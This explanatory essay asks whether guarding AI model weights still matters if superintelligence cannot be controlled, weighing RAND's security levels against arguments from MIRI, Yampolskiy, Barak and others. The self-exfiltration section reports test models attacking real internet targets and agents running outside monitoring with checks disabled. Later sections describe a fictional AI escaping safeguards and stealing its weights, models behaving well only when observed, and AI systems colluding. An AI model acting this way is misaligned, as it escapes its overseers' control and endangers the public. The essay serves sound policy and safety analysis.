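# Does securing AI model weights matter if superintelligence cannot be controlled?

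## What model weights are, how they get out, and how well they are guarded

Model weights are the numbers that an artificial intelligence (AI) model learns during training. They encode nearly everything the model can do, and anyone with a copy and enough computers can run the model without its developer. Weight security means preventing unauthorized people from getting a copy. It began as a way to protect an expensive product, and governments now also treat it as a matter of national security. Some people expect that nobody will be able to control superintelligence, meaning an AI system far better than the best humans at nearly every mental task, and conclude that guarding weights is hardly worth the effort.

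### What a copy contains

A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a long series of simple arithmetic steps. A program turns the user's text into lists of numbers and passes them through a stack of layers. A typical step in a layer computes

$$y = f(Wx + b)$$

where $x$ is the list of numbers going in, $y$ is the list coming out, $f$ is a fixed function, and $W$ and $b$ hold the learned numbers. (Engineers call $b$ the "biases", but in discussions of security "weights" covers both.) After the last layer the program reads off a probability for each possible next fragment of text, picks one, and starts again.

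Training sets the values of $W$ and $b$, which start out random. The developer runs enormous amounts of text through the model, measures how badly it predicts what comes next, shifts every number slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats. This takes a great deal of compute, the computing power needed to train or run models. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the American research organisation RAND, cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Developers now need billions of dollars of investment to train the most powerful models, according to ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026).

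Running a finished model is cheap by comparison. RAND put the cost at under half a cent per thousand tokens, the word fragments that models process. It also found that someone who has the weights needs only two other things to use them, the compute to run the model and its architecture. The architecture is the layout of the model's layers, a small piece of information that many employees know and that an expert might work out from the structure of the weights. The file of weights therefore holds the product of all the expensive work. For a model with a trillion weights stored at two bytes each, that file takes up two terabytes, which fits on a drive from an ordinary computer shop.

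Nobody can recall a weights file once it is out. Copying it leaves the original in place, so the developer may not notice, and the copy can run on someone else's machines without any connection to the developer's. Stolen access to an account, by contrast, can be revoked. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog's review of risk disclosures by Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, describes an example. In April 2026, contractors at data-labelling firms exploited a software flaw and obtained a key to Anthropic's models. For about two weeks the key gave access to Mythos Preview, a model the company was withholding from general release because of its hacking ability. Anthropic contained the breach within 90 minutes of learning about it, because the model was still running under its control and the contractors had never accessed the weights. It could not have shut down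 a stolen copy.

A thief who steals the weights gains the model's abilities without the developer's safeguards. Many of those safeguards are separate programs that screen requests and answers, or staff who watch for abuse and close accounts, and these stay with the developer. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests does change the weights, but someone who holds the weights can train the refusals away. In mid-2026, for example, Anthropic offered Fable 5 to the general public and Mythos 5 by invitation only. The reviewer notes that the two have identical weights. Only the screening around them differs, so a thief who took the weights of Fable 5 would also have Mythos 5.

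Stolen weights don't come with the data centres needed to serve a model to millions of users or run thousands of copies on a research problem. They also don't come with the staff who built the model or the methods they used. A later RAND study treats these methods, which it calls algorithmic insights, as a separate target. They are harder to guard than weights because they are spread across code, documents, conversations and people's memories. The study estimates that more efficient algorithms increase effective compute roughly threefold each year. Someone who steals the weights without that knowledge has one very good model but must find another way to build its successor.

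### Four ways weights spread

A leak is any unintended spread of weights, whether by theft, by an insider or by accident. Most people imagine theft by outsiders. The February 2026 edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* groups the ways in into six categories, including attacks on employees' devices, suppliers, cloud infrastructure and physical premises. A real operation would probably combine several. An attacker might plant malicious code in a component that the laboratory installs, capture an engineer's login with it, use the login to reach a machine that holds weights, and then move terabytes of data out unnoticed.

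That last step gives the defender an advantage, because the size of the file makes theft slow. Transferring two terabytes takes about 27 minutes over a connection of ten gigabits per second. If the defender caps traffic out of the protected area at ten megabits per second, the same transfer takes more than 18 days, which leaves much more time to detect it. Anthropic puts such limits first in its list of controls.

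Insiders can skip most of the chain. RAND counted one known case by 2024, and arguably a second, in which one of the most capable models of its day leaked irreversibly. These were a language model from Meta, in 2023, and one from the French company Mistral, in early 2024. Meta had shared its weights with approved researchers, and the weights soon appeared on a public forum. Mistral blamed an employee of a customer with early access. Neither developer had suffered a sophisticated hack. These cases are weak evidence about today's best-guarded models, which developers don't share in this way. But after the leaks, both models kept circulating and neither company could stop it.

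Some developers deliberately publish their weights for anyone to download, which makes the model open-weight. RAND points out that there is no value in guarding particular copies of a model that is already public. Whether developers should publish their strongest models is a separate policy dispute. Distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, copies abilities without moving any weights, so securing the weights does not prevent it.

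In the remaining route, a model working as an agent with access to its developer's computers could copy its own weights to machines outside. Researchers call this self-exfiltration, and Anthropic lists it among eight pathways by which a model with bad aims could contribute to catastrophe. The evidence so far is indirect. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, ran one hacking challenge 122 times across several models, with the normal safeguards removed and internet access deliberately switched on. In ten of the runs a model took action on the live internet against real targets, and in the worst case it tried to insert hidden malicious code into an open-source project. Anthropic also disclosed that an employee's agents had run on a cluster holding very sensitive resources, outside the company's automated monitoring and with permission checks turned off.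 The company found out only because one agent deleted a large number of jobs, apparently by mistake.

Neither episode, as described, involved a model copying its weights, and the institute's test conditions were far more permissive than normal use. But the second episode suggests that the access a model would need is sometimes already available to it. The blogger thezvi, who read the same August disclosures, writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that he is unconvinced the company could reliably stop a future model from getting out, which seems a fair reading.

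### RAND's scale for attackers and defences

Whether model weights are secure depends on who is trying to steal them. A 2024 RAND study led by Sella Nevo gave the field a common way to specify the attacker, which both companies and their critics now use. RAND's summary of the study lists 38 distinct attack vectors in nine categories, ranging from simple tricks on employees to a military takeover of the premises (RAND, 2024). The researchers included a vector if they found evidence that it had worked in the real world, if most of the experts who commented thought it new but likely, or if several experts vouched for cases that are not public.

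"Securing AI Model Weights" sorts attackers into five classes by skill and resources, and matches each class with a security level, a set of measures meant to stop attackers in that class.

| Security level | Attacker the measures should stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state hacking agencies |
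| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states |

RAND estimated how likely each class of attacker was to succeed with each attack vector. For example, it gave an amateur less than a 20% chance of finding and exploiting an existing flaw in the software that a model runs on, and the most capable state more than an 80% chance.

These percentages are rounded averages of expert opinion. RAND interviewed 32 people, including 14 senior staff at leading AI companies and six government security specialists, and most of those who gave scores scored fewer than half of the vectors. A theft usually needs several steps in a row, so a score of 80% does not mean an 80% chance of a successful theft. Three independent steps at 80% each all succeed only about half the time. But a determined state can try many routes and needs only one to work. Five independent routes at 20% each give a 67% chance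 that at least one succeeds. Real routes and steps are not independent, so neither calculation is a forecast. The example does show how far apart the ends of the scale are, and why a laboratory that can stop ordinary criminals may still be vulnerable to a foreign intelligence service.

### How well the leading laboratories are guarded

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic stand at or just below SL3. It cited two people familiar with the security assessments, according to the Reuters account in Daily Sabah. Brianna Rosen, a former White House national security official who has studied both companies' practices, told the newspaper that neither is "even fully at Rand SL-3", as quoted in Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026). She considers that level well short of what it takes to resist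 a state like China. RAND wrote its levels as guidelines, not as a certification scheme, so a rating like this is an assessor's judgement.

Anthropic has published much the same thing about itself, which is better evidence than unnamed sources. An appendix to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* covers the protections the company calls ASL-3, which is its own standard and different from RAND's SL3. The report says the company designed these protections to stop cybercriminals, politically motivated hackers and corporate spies. It explicitly excludes sophisticated insiders, and states that can chain together attacks on flaws the software's makers do not yet know about. Anthropic adds that no leading developer, itself included, can currently stop such attackers.

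In the February edition, Anthropic defined a "sophisticated insider" as anyone who has standing access to systems that process weights or can request temporary access, which would include an ordinary engineer with the right permissions. RAND's SL3 is supposed to deal with insiders, so excluding so broad a group fits a rating slightly below that level. OpenAI has made no comparable public admission, and the case there rests on the newspaper's sources and on Rosen.

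The appendix lists ten security controls at Anthropic, including the cap on outgoing traffic, a rule that a second employee must approve any access to weights, a ban on unapproved software, physical security keys for logging in, and hourly re-authentication for the most powerful accounts. Another control rejects sensitive operations from unapproved network locations, even when the login is valid, so a stolen password is of little use on the thief's own machines. Outsiders cannot fully judge how well these controls work, because Anthropic has redacted its caveats on six of them.

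Anthropic also expects protecting its weights to get harder. Its models run on a growing number of computers at providers whose security varies. Attackers' abilities are improving faster than defences, partly because of AI. Some safety measures, such as checking customers more strictly and making distillation more difficult, also make stealing the weights relatively more attractive because they close off other ways of getting at the models.

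Thieves may also be able to steal models more capable than the ones on sale. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that in August Anthropic disclosed an internal system, "Model 2", that was somewhat more capable overall than Mythos 5 and that the company had no plans to release. thezvi thinks the theft of Model 2 would be extremely bad and finds it unacceptable that Anthropic leaves state attackers out of scope. A developer can protect the public from a model by not releasing it, but only until someone steals the weights.

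The newspaper offered no evidence that Chinese hackers had stolen either company's models, according to ynet's *חשש בארה"ב* ("Concern in the US"). An Anthropic spokesperson told the newspaper that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, moved dozens of employees to security work and tightened the rules for using its development computers. ProtoThema reported that OpenAI called model security a top priority and pointed to several layers of protection, some of which use AI. Strengthening security much further, towards SL5, would cost money and slow development, and some of the measures RAND had in mind were not yet feasible when it wrote.

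If nobody will be able to control superintelligence, whoever builds it, does it still matter who gets a model's weights before superintelligence is built, and how soon they get them?

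## Deciding what is judged infeasible, and what follows for stolen weights

The argument that it doesn't matter is short. No single author sets out the whole of it, but several people defend parts, and together the parts run like this:

1. Nobody can control superintelligence.
2. Anyone who holds strong enough weights will push on to superintelligence.
3. So the outcome is the same whoever holds the weights.
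4. So a leak changes at most the date.

Control here means using any method to keep an AI system from doing grave harm against people's wishes. One method is alignment, or giving the system aims that people would endorse. Others are monitoring what it does, limiting what it can access and being able to shut it down.

The first two lines are premises, and the last two are meant to follow from them but don't follow from them alone. Line 3 also requires the assumption that an uncontrolled superintelligence is fatal to everyone, wherever someone builds it. Concluding "so don't bother guarding weights" from line 4 requires the assumption that the date matters very little.

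### Who defends the parts

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that has studied the problem for two decades, comes closest to lines 1 and 3. MIRI's *The Problem* argues that if anyone builds superintelligence with methods like today's, everyone dies, whether the builder is a company or an army, a democracy or a dictatorship. MIRI says superintelligence would not serve its owner as an ordinary weapon does, and compares it to a bomb that kills its owner along with everybody else at a moment nobody can predict. On this view, it doesn't help if the right people build it first. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes a camp that shares this view. Its members say they can't predict in detail what an escaped superintelligence would do, but they expect that human life would not survive it.

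Scott Alexander makes a more modest version of the point about models that developers give away. In *Open Questions On Open Weights* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), he writes that nobody currently knows how to align AI, so hobbyists aren't about to ruin something that the big companies have under control. He reasoned similarly in an earlier Astral Codex Ten essay, *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, where he grants that it could matter whether a company that cares about alignment gets to dangerous AI before one that doesn't, but calls the question "academic" for now. Both remarks describe the present state of knowledge, so they support line 3 only for as long as nobody knows how to align AI. The 2026 essay also concerns open-weight models, which trail the best closed ones by some months, whereas a thief could take the best closed model itself.

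Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, was asked in an exchange whether leaked models would help terrorists make biological weapons. He answered that if AI kills everyone, it will very likely be because the AI wanted to. He reasoned that killing everyone takes extensive planning, and people won't want to carry out such a plan because they don't want to die. Anyone who expects a weaker AI to kill everyone therefore has to explain why a stronger one didn't do it first. On his account, stolen weights running on a small set of computers would become deadly years after the same AI had become deadly on the world's largest clusters.

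Habryka's demand can be met, though, if the stronger system was guarded and the weaker, stolen copy was not. If a developer monitors its best model closely and limits what it can access, the first system free to act will be the most capable one that someone else runs without those measures. Habryka could reply that the safeguards won't hold against the stronger system, but that restates line 1, which his argument can't be used to support. He is also talking only about extinction, and sets smaller catastrophes aside because he thinks they matter far less.

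The premise that everyone who holds the weights will go on to build superintelligence is doubtful for most thieves. Stolen weights come without the developer's research methods, although Banerjee notes in *Why Steal Model Weights?* that if the developer trained the model on internal documents, the weights may contain trade secrets that the thief can extract by questioning the model. Habryka adds that dangerous uses of a model would take hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of compute, which is hard to hide, although he is unsure how far this applies to simply running a model. Alexander notes that people with open-weight models today can use them but can't improve on them, so they don't become leading laboratories.

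None of this helps the case for security much. If a criminal group can't build superintelligence, keeping the weights from it does little to reduce the risk from superintelligence. The premise matters for rival laboratories and states with large data centres, and even more for the original developer, who might stop if nobody else were close behind. MIRI doesn't accept that everyone must push on. It wants governments to halt development, and it counts the laboratories' lax information security among the signs that they aren't taking the danger seriously.

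### The claim that almost nothing else matters

Zach Stein-Perlman, who has tracked the safety practices of AI companies, takes nearly the opposite view to Habryka's. He writes that "approximately nothing else matters" if the leading laboratory can't keep its critical models from leaking to people who won't run them with great care.

Stein-Perlman reasons that a thief escapes the developer's monitoring and screening and can train away the model's refusals, so the only measures that still help are those a thief is unlikely to reverse. He names alignment and, perhaps, unlearning, which means removing dangerous knowledge from the model. A developer whose model might be stolen therefore has to make it safe even if it is stolen, which he considers much harder than making it safe to deploy.

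One reply to him denies that careful holders exist. Its writer expects every developer likely to have such a system to scale up about as fast as it can. A leak then adds more draws from the same bad distribution, which is worse than fewer draws but not drastically so. (The writer still favours work on securing weights, especially for the long run.)

How much an extra draw costs depends on how bad the distribution is. Suppose the leading developer's superintelligence would turn out well with probability $a$. Suppose that, if it did, a second superintelligence built from the stolen weights would still cause a catastrophe with probability $b$. The leak then raises the total chance of catastrophe by

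$$a \times b$$

With $b$ at 90%, a leak takes 45 percentage points off a developer's 50% chance of success. It takes nine points off a 10% chance, and less than one point off a 1% chance. The reply is right if $a$ is close to zero. But even for someone who is 90% sure that control will fail, a leak raises the chance of catastrophe by nine points, which is an enormous increase. The calculation favors security in one respect, because it assumes that the thief would never have reached superintelligence otherwise. The theft does less harm if the thief would have got there later anyway.

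The multiplication also shows why "nothing else matters" is wrong. Another commenter objected that the world may have several problems that are each fatal alone, such as a lack of progress on alignment, and that each would then matter a great deal. That seems correct. Perfect security around a model that its own developer can't control ($a = 0$) saves nobody, and progress on alignment makes security more valuable because there is then something to protect. Security also makes progress on alignment more valuable, since a developer who has worked out how to run a model safely gains little if someone else runs a stolen copy unsafely.

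A third commenter thought Stein-Perlman was overrating leaks because a thief is always behind the developer. On this view, the main danger comes from whoever first trains a model past some threshold, and a model its developer has already been using for a while is less worrying. The reply was that a thief could take the weights as soon as training ends. How far behind the thief would then be depends on compute and on what else the thief stole.

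### Five meanings of "infeasible"

"Nobody can control superintelligence" can mean at least five things, and the argument about leaks fails at a different step for each meaning. One of these meanings involves a safety tax, which is the time, money or performance a developer gives up to make a system safer.

| What "infeasible" means | Where the argument fails | What a leak then changes |
|---|---|---|
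| Impossible in principle | Premise 2: developers could stop at narrower systems | How many holders have to stop |
| Not achievable with present methods or in the time left | The unstated assumption that the date is worth little | The time left for finding better methods or agreeing to a halt |
| Achievable only at a safety tax that racing developers won't pay | Premise 1: a developer with a long enough lead could pay | Whether anyone has such a lead |
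| Achievable for weaker systems only | Line 3: until superintelligence arrives, it matters who runs the strongest systems | Whether those systems run with or without controls |
| Not achievable everywhere, but survivable | The unstated assumption that one uncontrolled superintelligence kills everyone | The balance between well-behaved and hostile systems |

### Impossible in principle

Roman Yampolskiy's *On Controllability of AI* (2020) makes the best-known case for the strictest reading. Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, asks how humanity can remain safely in control while benefiting from a superior form of intelligence. He deliberately takes the hardest version of the problem, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, and concludes that it has no solution. He thinks the best we can achieve is "safer AI", which isn't enough when human survival is at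 stake.

One of Yampolskiy's arguments is a short proof that people can't predict a superintelligence. If a person could accurately predict its decisions, that person could make the same decisions, and so would be as smart as the superintelligence. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person, so no one can. The proof works, but control doesn't require such accurate prediction. A mediocre chess player can't predict a strong program's moves but can confidently predict that it will win and follow the rules. Yampolskiy grants that better-than-random statistical prediction remains possible.

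His other main argument concerns whether control can be permanent. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which breaks down a podcast interview with him into premises, records that he compared permanent control to a perpetual motion machine. Guaranteeing safety forever would mean writing the most complex software ever and keeping it free of bugs for a century or more, which nobody has done even for simpler software. Mathematical proofs about programs can approach certainty but never reach it. A system that rewrites itself could also store parts of its code elsewhere, where a proof about the rest would not cover them. Unlike ordinary hacking, extinction would leave no chance to try again.

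These arguments make a permanent guarantee of control hard to believe in, but they don't show that control will fail soon, or even that it will probably fail within a lifetime. If control of one system fails with a probability of 0.1% a year, the chance that it lasts a century is about 90%. At 5% a year, it is under 1%. People would have very different futures under these two systems, though neither is perfectly safe. Yampolskiy would object that partial safety doesn't exist where extinction is concerned, and any constant yearly risk does eventually lead to failure. But if no guarantee is possible, spreading the weights to more holders makes things worse, because each holder adds another chance of failure. Five separate systems, each with a 0.1% yearly risk and failing independently, have only about a 61% chance of getting through the century without a failure.

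Yampolskiy also rejects the premise that everyone must keep working toward superintelligence. At a forum in Seoul in September 2026 he said, as quoted in Viet Nam News' *AI tools can bring benefits, but superintelligence poses different risks* (2026), "We don't have to create general superintelligence." He thinks narrow tools for particular problems, such as predicting how proteins fold, could deliver much of the benefit. If he is right, it matters a good deal how many holders the most capable general models have, because a few developers could agree to go no further but many holders could not.

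### Not with present methods, or not in the time left

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, and Nate Soares, its president, are at least as pessimistic about what happens next, but they don't claim that control is impossible in principle. In a passage that Yampolskiy quotes, Yudkowsky calls the impossibility claim enormously strong, because it covers every approach anyone has thought of or ever will, and a single counterexample would refute it. He says "impossible" can mean either that something has been mathematically proven impossible from stated axioms or that "I can't see any way to do that", and that he always means the second.

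Their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), accordingly limits its thesis to superintelligence built with "anything remotely like current techniques", a phrase quoted by the journalist Jakub Kraus in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (2025). Nobody can tell from a model's weights what aims it has ended up with, and a system can behave well under observation for reasons that stop applying later. Testing doesn't settle the matter either, because, MIRI argues, a situation in which an AI could actually take over differs fundamentally from every safe test, so the first real trial has to succeed.

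MIRI can cite OpenAI, a leading developer, on the narrow point about present methods. OpenAI wrote in July 2023 that its alignment techniques relied on human supervision, that people could not reliably supervise systems much smarter than themselves, and that the techniques would therefore not scale to superintelligence. Ten months later it disbanded the team it had set up to find better techniques. The 2023 statement is more than three years old, and OpenAI presented it as a reason for research, so it is better evidence that the problem was unsolved in 2023 than that it can't be solved in time.

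Kraus thinks the case that alignment is extremely difficult is weaker than it looks. Yudkowsky and Soares rely on a comparison with evolution, which selected humans for having offspring but produced a craving for ice cream. Kraus objects that no engineer could pause evolution, check its progress, add a test and change course. Kraus also thinks near-future AI systems might contribute useful ideas about alignment while still being well-behaved enough to use. MIRI replies that unaligned AI systems are unfit for the job, and that too few people in the field could tell a good proposal from a lethal one.

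If control is infeasible only with present methods, it matters when superintelligence is built, because methods can improve. But MIRI suspects that alignment could take multiple generations of researchers, and it doesn't expect even a well-funded crash programme to succeed. Securing weights might save a few months or years, which is almost nothing on that timescale. It would be valuable mainly if it helped bring about a much longer delay, such as the enforced halt that Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Someone who thinks researchers need perhaps two more years has a much more direct reason to protect the weights.

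People who are this pessimistic can still want security. *The Leopold Model Analysis and Reactions* reviews the plan of Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who argued that the United States should reach superintelligence first and secure its labs. The reviewer thinks such a path dooms humanity too often, and expects everyone to lose if developers push ahead without solving alignment. He still considers fixing security necessary but not sufficient.

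### Only at a safety tax that nobody in a race will pay

In this case, engineers could control superintelligence, or something close to it, if its developer went slowly enough. The obstacle is competition. Suppose the safer way to build a system takes six months longer, and the developer is nine months ahead of its nearest rival. It can build the system the safer way and still finish first. If a leak cuts its lead to two months, it has to choose between building the safer way and finishing first.

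The researcher Dan Braun argues in *Dan Braun's Shortform* that a thief who takes a raw model can skip the effort of operating it safely. This applies to any safety scheme that requires real effort beyond the raw model, such as monitoring the model and inspecting its internal workings. A reply to Braun extends the point to every sizeable safety tax, including slowing down.

Alexander gives a reason to think that no company will accept the tax alone. In Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* (2026), he estimates that removing any one company would slow AI progress by less than 10%. He thinks it more likely that the company's staff and computing power would move to rivals and progress would speed up. This is one writer's estimate, but the mechanism is plausible, and it explains why a developer might refuse to slow down even while believing that the race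 is dangerous.

Weight security matters most on this reading, because a leak could leave a developer too little time to use a feasible method. This assumes that a developer with a lead would use it for safety, which the reply to Stein-Perlman about draws from a bad distribution flatly contradicts. Anthropic's decision to delay training its next model by at least six weeks is some evidence against such a categorical claim. The evidence is weak because the company used the time for security, which also protects its business, and six weeks is short compared with the time that controlling superintelligence might take.

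### For weaker systems only

Almost everyone agrees that people can control some AI. Yampolskiy gives the example of a program that plays noughts and crosses, whose code an engineer can check line by line. The dispute is over how capable an AI can become and remain under human control. Yampolskiy doubts that people can control even current agents, which are AI systems that act on their own through a user's computer and accounts. Viet Nam News reported that when someone in Seoul asked him whether humans were truly in control of such systems, he said no and described many of the laboratories' safeguards as filters applied after the fact.

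The more hopeful view is that each generation of systems can help make the next one safe. According to Kraus, Yudkowsky and Soares object that an AI weak enough to test safely operates under different conditions from one strong enough to kill everyone. They compare relying on such tests to testing a spacecraft only on Earth and expecting it to survive near Mars. Kraus answers that they never make clear why they expect such a clean break between the two. If abilities grow smoothly, methods that worked on the last system may keep working for many generations, perhaps with repairs. Neither side can prove its case in advance. Which side is right matters for leaks because it determines how long careful developers will be able to control the powerful systems they build.

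During that period it matters very much who is running the strongest systems. One of Habryka's opponents in the exchange on biological weapons expected the period to last months or even several years. In that time an AI might make a dangerous attempt to take over that people could still stop, and decision-makers would then have seen the threat for themselves. But people can stop such an attempt only if the system is running somewhere they can intervene, and a stolen copy is not.

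Weight security also matters because the model may steal its own weights. In a story in Yudkowsky and Soares's book, an AI called Sable gets past its safeguards, secretly steals its weights and runs a copy that nobody monitors. Kraus notes that a real Sable might struggle to do this if AI companies tightened their security. Limits on outgoing traffic would slow down the model as well as a foreign spy. If the pessimists are right, these limits wouldn't contain a true superintelligence, but on this reading the systems that need to be contained are weaker than that.

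### Not achievable everywhere, but survivable

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard, rejects the assumption that one uncontrolled superintelligence is enough to kill everyone. In Windows on Theory's *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025), he compares such a system to North Korea, which might have ruled the world two hundred years ago with its present arsenal but is now a poor and isolated state because others are far stronger. Barak concludes that the damage an unaligned agent can do depends on its power relative to everyone else's. He agrees that humanity would be doomed if there were only one superintelligence and it wanted to destroy us.

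He measures intelligence, roughly, in units of compute. Some compute goes to attackers, some to defence and safety, and the rest to neutral business. More intelligence makes each unit more effective on both sides, so he expects the present order to hold as long as defenders have sufficiently more compute than attackers. He admits that the ratio needed for safety could change, since attackers might gain more from intelligence than defenders. But he thinks very large attacks get disproportionately harder as they grow, noting that killing a thousand people in one terrorist attack is much harder than killing the same number in many small ones.

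Barak's view depends on most of the powerful systems being on people's side, so he grants only that somebody will fail to control superintelligence, not that nobody can control it. Kraus reports an argument from Yudkowsky and Soares that in effect challenges this view. They reject the idea that other AI systems would keep a hostile one in check, because people wouldn't know how to steer any of them well enough and the systems might cooperate with one another and leave people out. If they are right, a balance of power among AI systems would protect nobody. Kraus thinks alignment may be easier than they suppose and might not have to be perfect to prevent widespread collusion.

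In Barak's view, the harm from a theft depends heavily on who the thief is. In an invented example, a defender has five times as much compute as a hostile state, and its model gets three times as much out of each unit than the state's does. The defender's advantage is 15 to 1, and it falls to 5 to 1 if the state steals the model. If a criminal group with a thousandth of the defender's compute stole the same model, the defender would still be ahead by 1,000 to 1. A small group might find an attack that needs very little compute. But if Barak is broadly right, security designed to stop criminals does little for this balance, and only thefts by rich states, which are also the hardest to prevent, could upset it.

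## Estimating how much time a leak takes away

On most readings of "infeasible", a leak is harmful because it uses up time, so it matters whether it uses up weeks or years. Trevor Levin, who works on AI policy, gave a numerical example of this in the same online exchange where Habryka played down how useful leaked models would be to terrorists. The numbers are invented, and one is wrong, but the example shows which quantities matter.

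### Levin's example

X, a leading company or country, has a model that can automate 90% of the tasks in AI research. Using all its compute, X could train a much better model in four months, and with that model's help reach something close to superintelligence in another four. Its rival, Y, has a fifth of the compute. If Y gets X's model, it can take the same two steps, but each takes five times as long, or 20 months. Otherwise, Y first needs about 18 months to build an equally good model. Levin's 80% range for that figure is 12 to 24 months.

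Neither side knows how long the steps will take. X thinks each of Y's steps could take from 5 to 80 months, again as an 80% range. Levin assumes X plans around the low ends. A leak then cuts the time X can count on from 17 months (12 while Y catches up plus 5 for what comes next) to 5.

But 5 months covers only one of the two steps Y has to take. For both, the low-end figures are 10 months with the leak and 22 without. The difference is 12 months whether we count one step or two, because it is just the time Y would have needed to match the stolen model.

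The next table compares these figures with the central estimates. It also shows how much of its compute X could use for safety and still finish before Y, if halving the compute it uses for progress would double its time to finish from eight months to sixteen.

| Estimate of Y's time to superintelligence | With the stolen model | Share X can spend on safety | Without it | Share X can spend on safety |
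|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levin's low end, one step | 5 months | None | 17 months | 53% |
| Low end, both steps | 10 months | 20% | 22 months | 64% |
| Central estimate, both steps | 40 months | 80% | 58 months | 86% |

Levin's conclusion is in the first row. With 17 months in hand, X can give half its compute to safety, take 16 months instead of 8, and still finish first. With 5 months, it can't be sure of finishing first even at full speed. If the arithmetic is corrected, X can go at full speed after a leak and finish first with two months to spare, but it still can't be sure of finishing first at half speed.

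The leak hardly matters under the central estimates. Y needs more than three years even with the stolen model, and the share of compute X can safely divert falls only from 86% to 80%. In this example, X has to hurry because of the leak only if it plans for the worst case.

X has less reason to plan that way than the low-end figures suggest, because they treat Y's luck as independent of X's, when much of it is shared. If the steps turn out to be easy, they will be easy for X too. If X goes at half speed and Y starts from the same model with a fifth of X's compute, Y can beat X only by getting more than two and a half times as much out of each unit of compute, or by having compute that X doesn't know about. Either could happen, but both are much less likely than the overlapping ranges suggest.

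Governments may plan for the worst case anyway. Levin supposes that each side fears the other's superintelligence would undermine nuclear deterrence or overturn its political system, and that neither can verify a promise by the other to spend half its compute on safety. Real decision-makers already reason this way. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, writing that democracies can slow down only by as much as their companies lead those of authoritarian states. When Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, nobody had a clear answer. If no lead ever feels large enough, extra months will produce less caution than Levin hopes.

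The example also assumes that X knows Y has the weights. If X doesn't find out, it won't hurry, but it will be relying on a lead it no longer has.

### A rule for other cases

Levin gives no general formula. A crude one, simplified from his example, is

$$\text{expected months lost} = p \times m$$

where $p$ is the chance that a rival steals the model and $m$ is the number of months by which the stolen model advances the rival. In Levin's central case $m$ is 18, so a 50% chance of theft costs an expected nine months of lead. Better security is worth the reduction in $p$ times $m$. Cutting the chance of theft from 60% to 20% would save about seven months.

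The date of the theft affects $m$ because the rival keeps working on its own model in the meantime. If Y would have matched X's model 18 months after X finished training but steals it after six months, Y gains 12 months. If Y steals it after 18 months, it gains nothing.

Second, later models help more with research. Levin assumes that Y can build on the stolen model as though Y had trained it, but a thief who takes only the weights doesn't have the methods behind them. Suppose the thief has to redo that work and can use the stolen model only as a research assistant. If the work would take $g$ months unaided, and the model speeds up research by a factor of $s$, the thief needs $g/s$ months and saves the rest:

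$$m = g\left(1 - \frac{1}{s}\right)$$

If $g$ is 18 months, a model that makes research 1.5 times as fast saves the thief six months, one that triples the speed saves 12, and one that multiplies it by ten saves about 16. These figures are somewhat too high if the thief already has useful models of its own. They also assume that the thief can run enough copies to get the full speed-up.

A thief who expects only one chance has a reason to wait for a better model. In AI 2027, a scenario that a group of forecasters published in 2025, Chinese leaders expect the American company to notice a theft and tighten its security, so they must decide whether to steal the current model or wait for the next one, which may be better guarded. A capable spy service that has had access for years may therefore not have used it yet. The lack of any known theft from the best-guarded laboratories is weak evidence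 that $p$ will stay low once the models are worth more.

Multiplying $p$ by $m$ gives an average loss that no leader will actually experience. In Levin's central case, X loses either 18 months or nothing. A cautious leader who can't rule out a theft may have to plan as though one had happened. Weak security would then take away time even if nobody steals anything.

### How the thief's compute changes the danger

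In Levin's example, the time Y takes after the theft is inversely proportional to its compute, so a fifth of the compute means five times the wait. In the same exchange, Habryka also expected compute to matter more than weights or methods, though he was far from certain.

A lead in compute can also be converted into a lead in time. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* reports an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that the top American laboratories have roughly 16 times as much compute as their Chinese counterparts, even counting what the Chinese rent abroad. From how abilities have grown with compute in the past, the institute infers that the Americans should be about 13 months ahead. If every doubling of compute counts equally, each adds a little over three months to the lead. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose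 The Race With China* estimates a slightly longer lead for the same advantage, equating a tenfold advantage in compute with one to two years.

The table applies both rules to a thief who starts from X's model on the day X finishes it. X needs eight months at full speed.

| Thief's compute compared with X's | Months to superintelligence, proportional rule | Months, with each doubling worth about three |
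|---|---|---|
| Equal | 8 | 8 |
| Half | 16 | 11 |
| A fifth | 40 | 15.5 |
| A sixteenth | 128 | 21 |

With a sixteenth of the compute, the thief needs more than ten years under the proportional rule but less than two under the second. The second rule comes from a period in which everyone's compute kept growing and methods kept improving, so a follower soon had the compute and methods the leader had used. The proportional rule is probably more accurate for an eight-month sprint with a nearly fixed stock of chips, while the second would be more accurate over several years.

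Caution also delays X less under the second rule. If X gives half its compute to safety, it finishes about three months later, compared with eight under the proportional rule. It would then reach superintelligence in about 11 months, roughly four months before a thief with a fifth of X's original compute. Under the proportional rule, it would still be two years ahead. X has time for some caution under either rule, but under the second it has far less room for error about what the thief can do.

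### Stealing first and securing afterwards

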